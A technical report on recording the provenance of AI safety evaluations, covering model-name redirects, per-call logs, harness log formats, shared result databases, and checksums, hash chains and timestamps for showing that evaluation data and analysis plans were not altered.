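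A safety result therefore involves two claims. The first is that a system behaved in a certain way, such as giving harmful responses to 12.0% of the requests. The second is that people who use the model's name today reach that same system. The evaluator's records can support the first claim even when the second is false.

A dated name fixes at most the model's weights, according to providers' own descriptions. Facchini found that four of the six companies reviewed offer names for versions that are meant to stay the same. Only Anthropic promises this without restrictions, and even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Providers usually publish dates for redirects and retirements, so evaluators can look them up. Facchini found that changes in how a provider serves the same model often have no published date, and that no contract in the review guaranteed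 that a particular model would stay stable.

### OpenAI's fingerprint field

OpenAI has offered a more detailed identifier than the model name, a short string called system_fingerprint returned with a response. OpenAI describes it as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request. Customers can't recompute it as they could a checksum, because OpenAI assigns the value and hasn't published exactly what it covers.

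Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this field could show that two requests had reached the same system. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names, or 11,600 per name. For each measurement, they sent the same prompt 100 times with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. All requests came from one US account with the same access token and a stable network address. Because the requests stayed the same, any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

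| Requested name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

No name came close to having a single fingerprint. If an evaluator picks two gpt-4.1 calls at random from the two months, the chance that their fingerprints match is the sum of all the *pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the share of calls with fingerprint *i*. This sum can't be larger than the largest share, 7.2%, so at least 92.8% of such pairs have different fingerprints. Even for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the name with the fewest distinct fingerprints, the figure is at least 81.2%.

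A changed fingerprint is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI advises developers to treat it as a signal that the underlying system has changed, but the change might be a different machine or a new version of the serving software, with little or no effect on the text. Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints and did not measure whether responses changed with them. They call a name unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but a count of fingerprints can't show which differences are material. The study shows that the fingerprint field can't serve as a stable reference, but not that gpt-4.1's safety differed across its 223 fingerprints.

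The fingerprints could still help to show which snapshot was behind an alias, although a served-model string with a date in it does that more directly. Of the 129 values seen for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, 121 also appeared under the alias gpt-4o, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to this snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with any other name in the study.

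Evaluators can't rely on the field being available in future. OpenAI has deprecated it, meaning developers should stop depending on it, and the company's newer Responses API doesn't return it. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers could instead use hardware attestation, in which secure hardware signs each response together with a description of the system that produced it.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

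One model name can also cover several checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights from different points in training. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network on which a model attempts a complete attack. The first finished the range in three of ten runs in April 2026, and a newer one finished it in six of ten in May.

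Someone quoting a completion rate for "Claude Mythos Preview" could therefore correctly cite UK AISI for either 30% or 60%. Combining the tests gives nine of twenty, or 45%, which describes neither checkpoint. Readers can interpret the figures only if the evaluator names the checkpoint with each one.

The samples are too small to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good at the task. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the checkpoint made no difference to the success rate. Nine of the twenty runs succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 62,120 of them, one checkpoint has at least six of the nine successes, so the p-value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. With the same success rates but thirty runs per checkpoint, the p-value would have been about 0.04.

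The newer checkpoint may well be better, but we can't tell from these counts whether it improved or just got lucky. Naming the checkpoint still matters because it lets later testers add runs to the right group. If they don't know which checkpoint produced which runs, collecting more data won't show whether the newer one is better.

### The minimum to record

For an **alias**, an evaluator should report the name as requested, the service, the exact times of the first and last calls, and every served-model string returned, with the number of calls for each. If the string changes partway through, the evaluator should report separate figures for the calls before and after the change. If the responses repeat only the alias, the evaluator should save the provider's page showing which model the alias pointed to and note the date of access, because providers can edit these pages later.

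For a **dated snapshot**, the evaluator should keep the same records, plus the release date and, if the name omits it, the year. The served-model string is still necessary, especially for calls made on the day of a redirect, because Google's changelog gives the day but not the hour. Just before publication, the evaluator should check whether the name still leads to the same model. In the invented example, the 20 May report should add that Google redirected the name to gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 on 6 May, after the run ended.

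An evaluator testing a **pre-release checkpoint** depends on the provider to say which checkpoint is running. The report should give the provider's identifier for it or, if the provider won't share one, the evaluator's own label and the date access began. If the provider swaps the checkpoint during testing, the later runs need a new label. The evaluator should also record which safeguards were active and ask the provider in writing whether the released model uses the same checkpoint. If the provider doesn't confirm that it does, the report should attribute the result only to the tested checkpoint.

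## What should the provenance log of an evaluation record?

On 14 September 2025, Facchini's software sent 21,600 requests to four hosted models but didn't save the served-model strings. A year later, the only remaining evidence of which models had answered was the collection code and, for every model except gpt-4.1, the providers' billing records. The billed input-token totals for the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek models matched Facchini's own records to within a few per cent.

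This evidence is indirect. The code shows which model name the software requested, and a bill shows that the provider charged for about the right amount of text. The names returned with the responses would have been better evidence, and storing all 21,600 would have taken less than half a megabyte. In the 2026 waves, Facchini logged the requested and returned names for every call, and they always matched.

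Evaluators can rarely recover a missing field afterwards, so they should decide what to log before the first call. A useful log covers each call, the run as a whole and the analysis used to calculate the main reported result from the responses.

### Each call

Suppose again that the target model in the invented example was gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 and that the run took place on 28 April 2025. The call record for one of the 500 requests might look like this:

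```json
{
  "prompt_id": "0137",
  "service": "Gemini API",
  "requested_model": "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25",
  "request_body": {
    "contents": [{"parts": [{"text": "[full text of request 137]"}]}],
    "generationConfig": {"temperature": 0, "maxOutputTokens": 2048}
  },
  "attempts": [
    {"sent_utc": "2025-04-28T09:53:58Z", "error": "503 unavailable"},
    {"sent_utc": "2025-04-28T09:54:07Z",
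     "received_utc": "2025-04-28T09:54:21Z"}
  ],
  "response_id": "r-7f3a91",
  "served_model": "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25",
  "stop_reason": "STOP",
  "raw_response": "[full response, exactly as received]"
}
```

| Field | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| prompt_id | Which of the 500 requests this was |
| service, requested_model | Where the harness sent the request and which model it asked for |
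| request_body | The exact wording and settings |
| attempts | When the call took place and whether an earlier attempt failed |
| response_id | Which call to ask the provider about |
| served_model | Which model answered, according to the provider |
| stop_reason | Whether the model finished its response or something cut it off |
| raw_response | What the provider returned, before the harness processed it |

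The request body is a better record of the settings than a sentence in the methods section. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 for the models that accept one. Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't, so it ran with its "effort" setting on low, and gpt-5.6-sol ran with its reasoning effort set to "none". A report that gave only "temperature 0.7" would be wrong about Claude and incomplete about gpt-5.6-sol. The saved body also shows which settings the evaluator left at the provider's defaults.

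The times need to be clock times, preferably in UTC so that nobody has to guess the time zone. A sequence number can't replace them. In five of Facchini's October runs, the repetition number gives the order of the calls but not the time between them.

The log should record each response's stop reason, because a response cut off at the length limit may look harmless only because the harmful part hadn't started yet. A provider's filter can also block a response. Suppose a filter blocked 20 of the 500 responses and the harness saved them as empty text. The judge would presumably label them not harmful, which leaves the rate at 60/500, or 12.0%. That is a fair figure for the whole service, but someone interested in the model without the filter might prefer 60/480, or 12.5%. Without stop reasons, a reviewer can't calculate the second figure or tell that the two differ.

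Empty responses have distorted real results. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford University harness, and compared the scores with HELM's official records item by item. On one reasoning benchmark, the official responses from Pythia, a family of open models, were empty and scored zero. In the new run, the responses contained text and scored low but above zero. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model was served, but anyone who saw only the official score would have blamed the model.

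Retries can change a result too. Repeating a call after a network error is harmless, but some harnesses may treat a refusal as a failed call and try again. Suppose every response has a 12% chance of being harmful and is otherwise a refusal. With one retry after each refusal, the share of requests that get a harmful response rises to 1 − 0.88², or 22.6%. The rise would be smaller in practice because models refuse some requests almost every time, but a reader who didn't know about the retries would still overestimate how often a single call gets a harmful response.

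In the 2026 waves, Facchini's software retried failed calls up to eight times, waiting longer before each retry. One retry left an exact duplicate in the log, which held 248,401 calls across the three waves. Facchini found and removed it, leaving 248,400. A single duplicate hardly affects an average, but a fault that duplicated thousands of calls would be just as easy to find in a log like this.

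### The run as a whole

Some facts apply to every call in a run, so the evaluator can record them once. They include the version of the prompt set, the harness and its version, the system prompt, the tools available to the model, the state of any safeguards, and the judge model with its instructions.

A name and version may not be enough to identify the prompt set. Batzner and colleagues couldn't compare their scores with HELM's on a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same item. They had followed HELM's recipe, but the data-processing software had since changed the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different listings. If an evaluator picks 500 requests from a larger collection, the log should contain those 500 requests as well as the code that picked them.

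The harness can change a score a lot. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8 because the harnesses differed. A second team that tried to reproduce the 63.7 with the other harness would probably think something had gone badly wrong.

The log should record which safeguards were active, because one model name can cover versions with and without them, as in CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5. For a hosted model, the evaluator often has only the provider's statement about this. In that case, the log should include the statement and its date.

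The log should record the judge model's name and its full instructions, since the instructions define "harmful". It should also keep a separate record of each of the 500 calls to the judge, because a provider can redirect the judge's name to a different model mid-run as easily as the target's. The headline number could then change even if the target model stayed the same.

### From responses to the headline number

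The last part of the log covers what the evaluator did with the responses. It should record every exclusion and the reason for it, the parsing rules that turn a response into a label or number, and the version of the analysis code.

Suppose the judge in the invented example gave an unusable answer, such as a long discussion with no label, for 10 of the 500 responses. The evaluator found 60 harmful responses among the other 490. Leaving out the 10 gives a harmful rate of 60/490, or 12.2%. Counting them as harmless gives 12.0%, and counting them as harmful gives 14.0%. Each choice is defensible, so a reviewer needs to know which one the evaluator made.

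Facchini had to make a similar choice about 251 responses, 0.1% of the total, that didn't follow the single-line format. In one model's run, the failures were concentrated in certain kinds of founder profile and certain hours, so deleting them would have biased that model's estimate upward. Facchini instead applied a fixed rule, re-reading each response from its last valid line beginning "invest:". This recovered all 251, and an independent re-coding agreed every time. Facchini also repeated the analysis without them as a robustness check.

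The log should also contain each metric's formula or the code that implements it, because the same name can refer to different calculations. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. If *L* is the model's total loss on the text, some software calculates exp(*L*/number of tokens) and some calculates exp(*L*/number of words). For Llama-2-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 with the first formula and 8.79 with the second, from the same *L*. Safety metrics have similar ambiguities. An "attack success rate" can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the second figure can be much higher.

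### Linking the records

A folder of responses, verdicts and scripts doesn't by itself show how they fit together. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, offers a general way to describe this. It has three basic concepts:

- An **entity** is a thing, such as a file or a number.
- An **activity** is something that happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities.
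- An **agent** is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

The invented example has three main activities:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 500 requests, settings | 500 responses | Evaluator, harness, Google |
| Judging | 500 responses, judge instructions | 500 verdicts | Evaluator, harness, judge's provider |
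| Counting | 500 verdicts, exclusion rules | 12.0% | Evaluator, analysis script |

PROV has standard names for the links. The collection "used" the requests, each response "wasGeneratedBy" the collection, and the collection "wasAssociatedWith" the evaluator. A reviewer can follow these links backwards from the 12.0% to find every file that contributed to it. The links also show which steps a mistake affects. If the judge instructions were wrong, the evaluator has to redo the verdicts and the count but can keep the responses, whereas a mistake in the requests means redoing everything after them.

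A PROV record can be valid even if the history it describes is false. For example, the first row names Google as an agent because the evaluator believes that Google's servers produced the responses, but PROV doesn't include a check that they did.

Keeping such records needn't slow an evaluation down. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, which compared hosted and local models, also provides a provenance protocol that makes variation between responses detectable, with a stated overhead of less than 1%. That figure is plausible because the successful attempt in the call record above took 14 seconds, and writing a few kilobytes to disk takes far less than 1% of that (0.14 seconds).

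### What common harnesses save

Most evaluators already have a log, because their harness writes one. Inspect, HELM and the widely used open-source lm-evaluation-harness all save much of what a reviewer needs, but organise it differently. The HELM column and some of the lm-evaluation-harness entries below come from Batzner and colleagues, who wrote software that converts all three formats into a common one.

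| | Inspect | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | In the main log file | In a separate file of requests | In an optional file for each task |
| Times | Start and end of each sample | Time of each request | Date of the run |
| Settings | Settings at the start, plus later changes | Settings for the run and each request | Settings for each task |
| Scores | Each sample and overall | Each item, usually with a file of overall statistics | Each item (optional) and overall |

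Inspect's log has the most detail about the software. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the version of each software package and the Git commit, which identifies a saved version of the evaluator's code. Another field shows whether the code had uncommitted changes. If it did, a reviewer who downloads that commit may not have the code that ran. Inspect also records when a sample fell back to a different model, which errors led to retries and who changed a setting during the run.

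One of Inspect's defaults is less suitable for tests of hosted models. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect saves the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. This saves storage and is enough to check that the harness is sending what it should. The log still contains every prompt and response in Inspect's own format, so replay remains possible. But if a provider returns a field that Inspect doesn't carry over into that format, the evaluator loses it for most calls. The option `--log-model-api` saves every raw request and response, which seems well worth the extra storage for a hosted model that may disappear within a year.

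Inspect also lets people correct scores after a run. It keeps the original value and adds the new one to a history, with the time, the name of the person who made the correction and, if they give one, a reason. This documents honest corrections well but can't detect changes made to the file by other means. Another command exports the configuration of a past run so that someone can start a new one with the same settings, though this restores only the evaluator's side of the setup.

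Whether lm-evaluation-harness saves a model's responses depends on how the evaluator starts the program. Its *CLI Reference* lists `--log_samples` as an option that saves all the model's inputs and outputs, but the option works only if the user also specifies where to save the results. The Python interface saves the samples by default, according to *entry points*. Two people could therefore run the same benchmark with the same software, and only one would have responses for a reviewer to check.

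HELM stores a run in several files. One holds the specification, another holds the requests with their prompts, responses and times, and others hold the statistics. The public release of a HELM benchmark for call centres, hosted by Stanford NLP (2025), has separate files for the run specifications and the runs. Separate files make it easy to read the settings without downloading much else, but anyone who archives a HELM run has to keep all the files together.

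### A common format for results

These differences make it hard to compare results from different harnesses, and many published results come from papers or leaderboards with no log. Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, provides a shared format and a public database that anyone can submit results to. By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results that were originally in 31 formats.

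Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks of metadata. The first gives the source, including whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the evaluation. The second identifies the model and how the evaluator reached it, for example through a hosting company. The third gives settings such as temperature. The fourth contains the results and explains how to read them, for example that a lower toxicity score is better.

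The optional fifth block points to a companion file with one line per item. Each line can contain the prompt, the response, the correct answer and the score. In the invented example, the record would preserve the 12.0% and the settings without this file, but a reviewer would need the file to recount the labels or apply a different judge.

Records cannot be changed once the project accepts them, because a later study may already depend on them. To correct a mistake, the contributor adds a new record, and the project keeps the old one with a pointer to its replacement. A record found to be based on faulty data stays in the database with a retraction notice and a reason. The maintainers describe this procedure as a proposal, since nobody had disputed a submission when they wrote it. Each run also has its own identifier, so the database can hold conflicting results for the same model and benchmark,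 as it does with the two LLaMA scores.

Every Eval Ever accepts records with many gaps because a stricter standard would exclude most existing results. More than 98% of the runs in the database don't say which platform served the model. Rerunning everything isn't a realistic alternative. Retired hosted models can't be rerun at all, and Batzner and colleagues estimate that a full rerun would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one, even if every benchmark were short and simple.

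Evaluators may feel less pressure to report everything if the format accepts gaps. The format partly makes up for this by showing unknown settings as missing, whereas some software would fill in a default value that a later reader could mistake for the real one. Accepting gaps makes sense for old results, whose settings may be lost, but that reason doesn't apply to an evaluator planning a new run.

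Even a complete Every Eval Ever record can't replace the original log of a hosted model. The format requires the record's creation time but not the time of the evaluation, so a valid record may not show which of several redirected models answered. The project's converter for Inspect logs may also replace a requested name such as openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini with the more specific openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, based on information returned with the responses. This makes records easier to compare, but a reader who wants to check for a redirect needs both names. Batzner and colleagues similarly point out that their format can show that two results disagree, but not always why if details about how the model was served are missing.

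### How much evaluators report now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information is public. They merged run data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and counted 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the fields they consider necessary to rerun the evaluation.

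The minimum is very low. For most benchmarks, it is two settings, the temperature and the maximum response length. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, it also includes the harness, the agent's plan and the limits on its work. It doesn't include a seed or the hardware. Even the 1,763 combinations that pass may therefore lack most of what a good call record contains.

The figure may overstate the problem in some respects. A missing temperature isn't always an omission, since some models don't accept one. But the maximum length alone is missing from 95.6% of the combinations, so removing temperature from the list would barely change the result. A more serious limitation is that the audit covers only what reached the database. A paper might give the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the record, and an evaluator might have a complete log that they never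 published. The audit is good evidence about public reporting but can't show how many evaluators keep good records in private.

Reuel and colleagues also compared reports by model developers with reports by third parties, using 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both kinds of report exist. They used the same pairs for both because developers and third parties tend to report different benchmarks, and some benchmarks may be better documented than others. On average, the third-party reports filled in 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields, while the developers' reports filled in 0.0%.

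The outsiders' reports aren't good either. With two basic fields, 16.6% is about what one would see if one report in six gave both settings and the other five gave neither. The developers' zero is still striking, because a developer that runs its own evaluation can easily find out which settings it used. The most likely explanation is that developers publish scores in tables and blog posts without the settings, or with the settings in notes that didn't make it into the database. The sample is also small and unlikely to be typical, since 98.2% of all the pairs in the audit have results from only one party.

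The missing settings matter most when reports disagree. In the audit, Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold they chose. Some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs, which the threshold doesn't account for. Others may come from a different harness, temperature or length limit, but readers can't check this if one of the reports omits its settings.

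## What does a checksum prove about evaluation data?

In the invented example, only the evaluator has handled the log files between the run and the reviewer's download. Copying may have cut off the last few lines, or the evaluator may have changed some awkward labels. Checksums reliably reveal accidental damage, but they reveal deliberate changes only if the reviewer has the original checksum from somewhere the evaluator couldn't edit.

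### How hashing works

A checksum is the output of a cryptographic hash function, so many papers call it a hash or digest. For a file of any length, SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes give the same value on any computer, and changing one character gives a completely different value. Suppose two models, asked for a sentence that uses every letter of the alphabet, give the same well-known answer, but only one adds a full stop:

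| Response | SHA-256 |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c |

The two checksums have the same digit in only one of the 64 positions. Two random values would agree in about four, so nothing in the checksums suggests that the responses are nearly identical.

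A matching checksum is strong evidence that a file is unchanged, because nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same checksum. Someone trying altered files at random would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. An evaluator who prepares both files in advance can use any two that match, but finding such a pair would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Older hash functions don't offer this protection. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) mentions SHA-1 and MD5 as examples of hash functions, and researchers have since produced pairs of different files that share a checksum under each one. With such a pair, an evaluator could publish one checksum and decide later which file to release.

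### Why JSON needs a fixed form

Checksums depend on the exact bytes in a file, and two programs can write the same call record in different bytes. These two lines contain the same data:

```json
{"temperature": 0.0, "prompt_id": "0137"}
{"prompt_id":"0137","temperature":0}
```

The first is 41 bytes long and the second is 36, so their checksums differ. If a reviewer's software loads a record and saves it again, the checksum may change even though the data are the same.

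*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) solves this by defining a single canonical form for each record. A program removes the spaces between elements and sorts the keys, including those of nested objects, but leaves lists in their original order. It writes numbers in a fixed way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5, and saves the text in UTF-8. A euro sign then becomes the same three bytes whether the original file contained the sign itself or the code `\u20ac`. The second line above is the canonical form of both lines.

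The scheme keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it can lose information in long numbers. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Evaluators should therefore store long seeds and identifiers as text.

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by hashing each saved file as it is and never rewriting it. The canonical form is useful when they want a checksum for each record and the records pass through a database or another program.

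### A manifest for the 500 requests

In the invented example, the evaluator can build the manifest as the run proceeds, computing each checksum as soon as the file is final:

| When | File | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | prompts.jsonl | The 500 requests |
| Before the first call | judge.txt | The judge's instructions |
| Before the first call | code.tar | The harness and the analysis script |
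| Before the first call | Container image | The operating-system files and software libraries that the code needs |
| After the last response | responses.jsonl | The 500 frozen outputs with their call records |
| After the last verdict | verdicts.jsonl | The 500 calls to the judge |

The manifest lists each file's name, length and SHA-256 value. The evaluator can copy the digest that image registries already use for the container image. An image's tag, such as "latest", isn't enough because it can move to a new version, as a model alias can.

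Finally, the evaluator hashes the manifest and prints the hash in the published report. Changing any listed file changes its line in the manifest and therefore the manifest's hash, so this one 64-digit value covers the whole artifact. A reviewer can recompute all the checksums with one command.

*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026), a benchmark of tools that shorten error logs for language models, uses a manifest of this kind to guard against accidental changes. The manifest contains checksums for 10 schemas, 3 prompts, 4 evaluators, 10 baselines and 35 case files, and automatic checks block a release if any committed file has changed. But each of the 35 cases has five files, so readers have to open the manifest to see which ones it covers.

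A checksum can also cover less than its label suggests. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested a downloadable Mistral model whose weights came in several files, but hashed only the first file to be loaded. The manifest records this. Without that note, a reader could assume the checksum identified the whole model.

A failed checksum shows that a file has changed, but the reviewer still has to find out why and whether the change is harmless. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how a model's persona changes over long coding sessions, came with checksums for 15 planning documents. In the copies sent to reviewers, nine matched and six failed, only because the researchers had replaced the author line to keep the review anonymous.

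### Saved responses and new ones

An evaluator would usually learn very little about the model by sending the 500 requests again and comparing the new responses' checksums with the old ones. The wording often varies between calls, and any difference changes the checksum.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) compared 450 pairs of AI agent runs in a simulated market that began with the same prompt. The first responses were identical in only 44.9% of the pairs. At that rate, about 275 of the 500 new checksums in the invented example would fail to match, even if the share of harmful responses stayed at 12.0%. The evaluator also could not tell from the checksums whether a response had gained a comma or had changed from a refusal into instructions for making a weapon.

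Matching checksums can also mislead, because two different models may both answer "I can't help with that." and a cached response will always match. Evaluators should use checksums to verify that saved responses haven't changed, and compare labels or rates when they collect new responses.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

If someone alters one response, the manifest shows that responses.jsonl has changed but not which of its 500 records. The evaluator could publish 500 separate checksums, but more compact methods can also protect individual records.

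A **hash chain** links each record to the one before it. If *H* is the hash function, *rₜ* is record *t* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the chain is

*hₜ* = *H*(*rₜ* ‖ *hₜ₋₁*).

The harness can compute each value as the response arrives. Changing record 137 later would change all 364 values from *h*₁₃₇ to *h*₅₀₀. A checker can detect this change with only the original final value.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) tested a similar chain on ten successive versions of a small model's weights. The researchers shifted the weights at step 3 by 0.01 and recomputed the rest of the chain, which changed all eight values from step 3 onwards. They detected the change by comparing the new final value with the original one. Without a copy of that original value, the recomputed chain would have looked just as valid.

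Checking a single record in a hash chain is inconvenient because a reviewer has to follow the chain from that record to the end. A **Merkle tree** makes the check much shorter. To build one, the evaluator hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until only one value, called the root, remains.

With four records, A to D, a reviewer who wants to check C needs the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The reviewer hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the final value with the published root.

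For 500 records, nine such sibling hashes are enough, because 2⁹ = 512. To check record 137, the reviewer combines its hash with these in turn:

| Step | Records covered by the sibling hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 138 |
| 2 | 139–140 |
| 3 | 141–144 |
| 4 | 129–136 |
| 5 | 145–160 |
| 6 | 161–192 |
| 7 | 193–256 |
| 8 | 1–128 |
| 9 | 257–500 |

The nine hashes take up 288 bytes and cover all the other 499 records. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) applies this method to the logs of machine-learning systems, publishing only the root and keeping the logs private. *MemMark* (2026), a system for tracing changes in AI agents' long-term memory, stores each record's sibling hashes with the record, so a checker can verify a surviving record even if others are missing. An evaluator could use the same approach to release only a sample of sealed records.

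Hashes don't always hide private records. If record 138 contained only its number and the label "harmful" or "not harmful", anyone could hash both versions and see which matched the record's hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) prevents this kind of guessing by adding a random number, called a nonce, to the data before hashing.

### What the evaluator can still change

Suppose the evaluator changes 15 of the 60 harmful labels to harmless, which lowers the headline number to 45/500, or 9.0%. The evaluator can compute new checksums in seconds, and the new manifest will match the new files. Hash chains and hash trees can be recomputed in the same way. Someone who had noted the old checksum would see the difference, but someone with only the final folder would not.

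A checksum also doesn't show when the file was created. The file's timestamps don't prove this either, since the evaluator can set them to any value.

A checksum also doesn't show that the data are complete. An evaluator could send the 500 requests three times and publish only the run with the lowest rate, and every checksum in the manifest would still match. To find gaps, a reviewer needs a list of what the data should contain. Xue's verification software, for example, rejects missing or duplicate results because the second part of the study should contain exactly 600 combinations of task and model. This check would catch a deleted response but not an unreported extra run.

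Data that matches its checksum can still be wrong. If the judge mislabelled 20 responses, the file will match with those 20 mistakes in it. The responses may not come from the named model, since an evaluator can hash text from any source. Xue states that the verification software doesn't establish that the provider's responses are authentic or that the tasks are representative.

### What an outside timestamp adds

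To show that a manifest existed by a certain time, the evaluator needs a record that somebody else controls. The usual method is the protocol by Adams and colleagues, known as RFC 3161, which works as follows:

1. The evaluator sends the manifest's checksum to a time-stamping authority.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key reserved for timestamps.
3. The evaluator stores the signed token with the manifest.
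4. A reviewer verifies the signature and compares the checksum in the token with the manifest's.

The timestamping authority never sees the prompts or responses. It checks that the checksum is the right length for its hash function, but under the protocol it may not examine the value further. The reviewer has to trust the authority to keep its clock accurate and its signing key secure.

In the invented example, the last response arrived around 11:47 UTC on 28 April 2025. If the evaluator gets a timestamp for the responses at 12:30, any later edit is detectable, but an edit in the 43 minutes before that isn't. If the evaluator waits until publication on 20 May, edits made during the 22 days before then would be undetectable.

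OpenTimestamps, a free service, dates checksums without relying on a single authority. It combines many users' checksums in a Merkle tree and records the root in a block of the Bitcoin ledger, which anyone can inspect. The drawback is that users must wait for a block. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used the service to date each step of its research plan before carrying it out. For three steps, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is the researchers' own logs.

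A dated deposit in a public archive also works. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered checksums of its study files with OSF, a public research registry, four times between 13 and 16 October 2026. The registrations stayed private until the paper appeared, but OSF had already recorded their dates. For changes made between registrations, readers have to rely on the researchers' private records.

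The date the archive recorded is the one that counts. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) reports that, according to OSF's log, one of the study's registrations was approved after the researchers had accessed the data in question. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists its planning documents with checksums and the file times from the researchers' own computer, but acknowledges that depositing the documents now can't prove when they were written.

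A timestamp can't show what happened to the data beforehand. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) is unusually clear about this limit. The study gave GPT-4.1 sixteen personas and had it play strategic games. Anyone can verify 4,916 of its runs without calling a model, and the 4,896 that used a language model replay byte for byte. For the later phases, the records include the provider's response identifiers and checksums of the requests.

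Nakajima points out that the provider didn't attest to the individual responses and that the software didn't chain them together as they arrived. Readers can use the manifests and outside timestamps to detect changes made to the released database after publication, but not to check whether someone altered the data before sealing it. An exact replay can't settle that either, because altered responses would replay just as exactly.

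A hash chain timestamped every hour would have reduced this gap to about an hour. It couldn't have closed the gap completely, because whoever controls the software can change a response before first hashing it.

Timestamps also don't prevent an evaluator from timestamping checksums of several versions and revealing only the most convenient version. The timestamp tokens that Adams and colleagues describe don't identify who requested them, and outsiders can't tell from a checksum what data it was computed from. A public registry makes this selective reporting harder if it lists all of a researcher's registrations, including those that never led to a paper.

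### Plans hashed before the data

Researchers also use checksums to show that they chose their analysis before seeing the results. In the invented example, the evaluator might write down in advance how to count responses that the judge couldn't label, because that choice can change the headline number from 12.0% to 14.0%. A checksum of the plan shows whether anyone edited it later, but not whether the plan predates the data.

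The files released with Xue's study link its plan, tasks and results by checksum, which shows that they agree with one another. But Xue could have rewritten all of them, and no third party had dated them, so the paper calls the design "internally hash-bound rather than preregistered". It also discloses that, under a rule outside the hashed plan, the outcome helped determine whether this part of the study should become a paper of its own. Even a plan proven to predate the results may therefore not cover every choice that affected what readers see.

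Atta-Duncan uses "protocol-fixed" for a plan that no outside registry holds. *ContextEcho* says that its checksums establish the integrity of its plans, but that the evidence that they predate the data is the dates written in the documents. These descriptions are modest but accurate, and they show readers which parts of the timeline they must take on trust.

An outside timestamp on the plan is not enough, because the data might be even older. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, addressed the timing of both. The study tested whether two models would turn a written theory into more similar programs if the text used explicit instructions rather than connected prose. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments, then assigned the formats using sixteen random bits from a later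 release of the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers.

Nobody could have known those bits when Panossian sealed the plan, so readers can confirm without trusting the author that the plan came before the assignment. Neither hypothesis held up. The paper reprints the sealed plan unchanged, including three statements that are no longer true.

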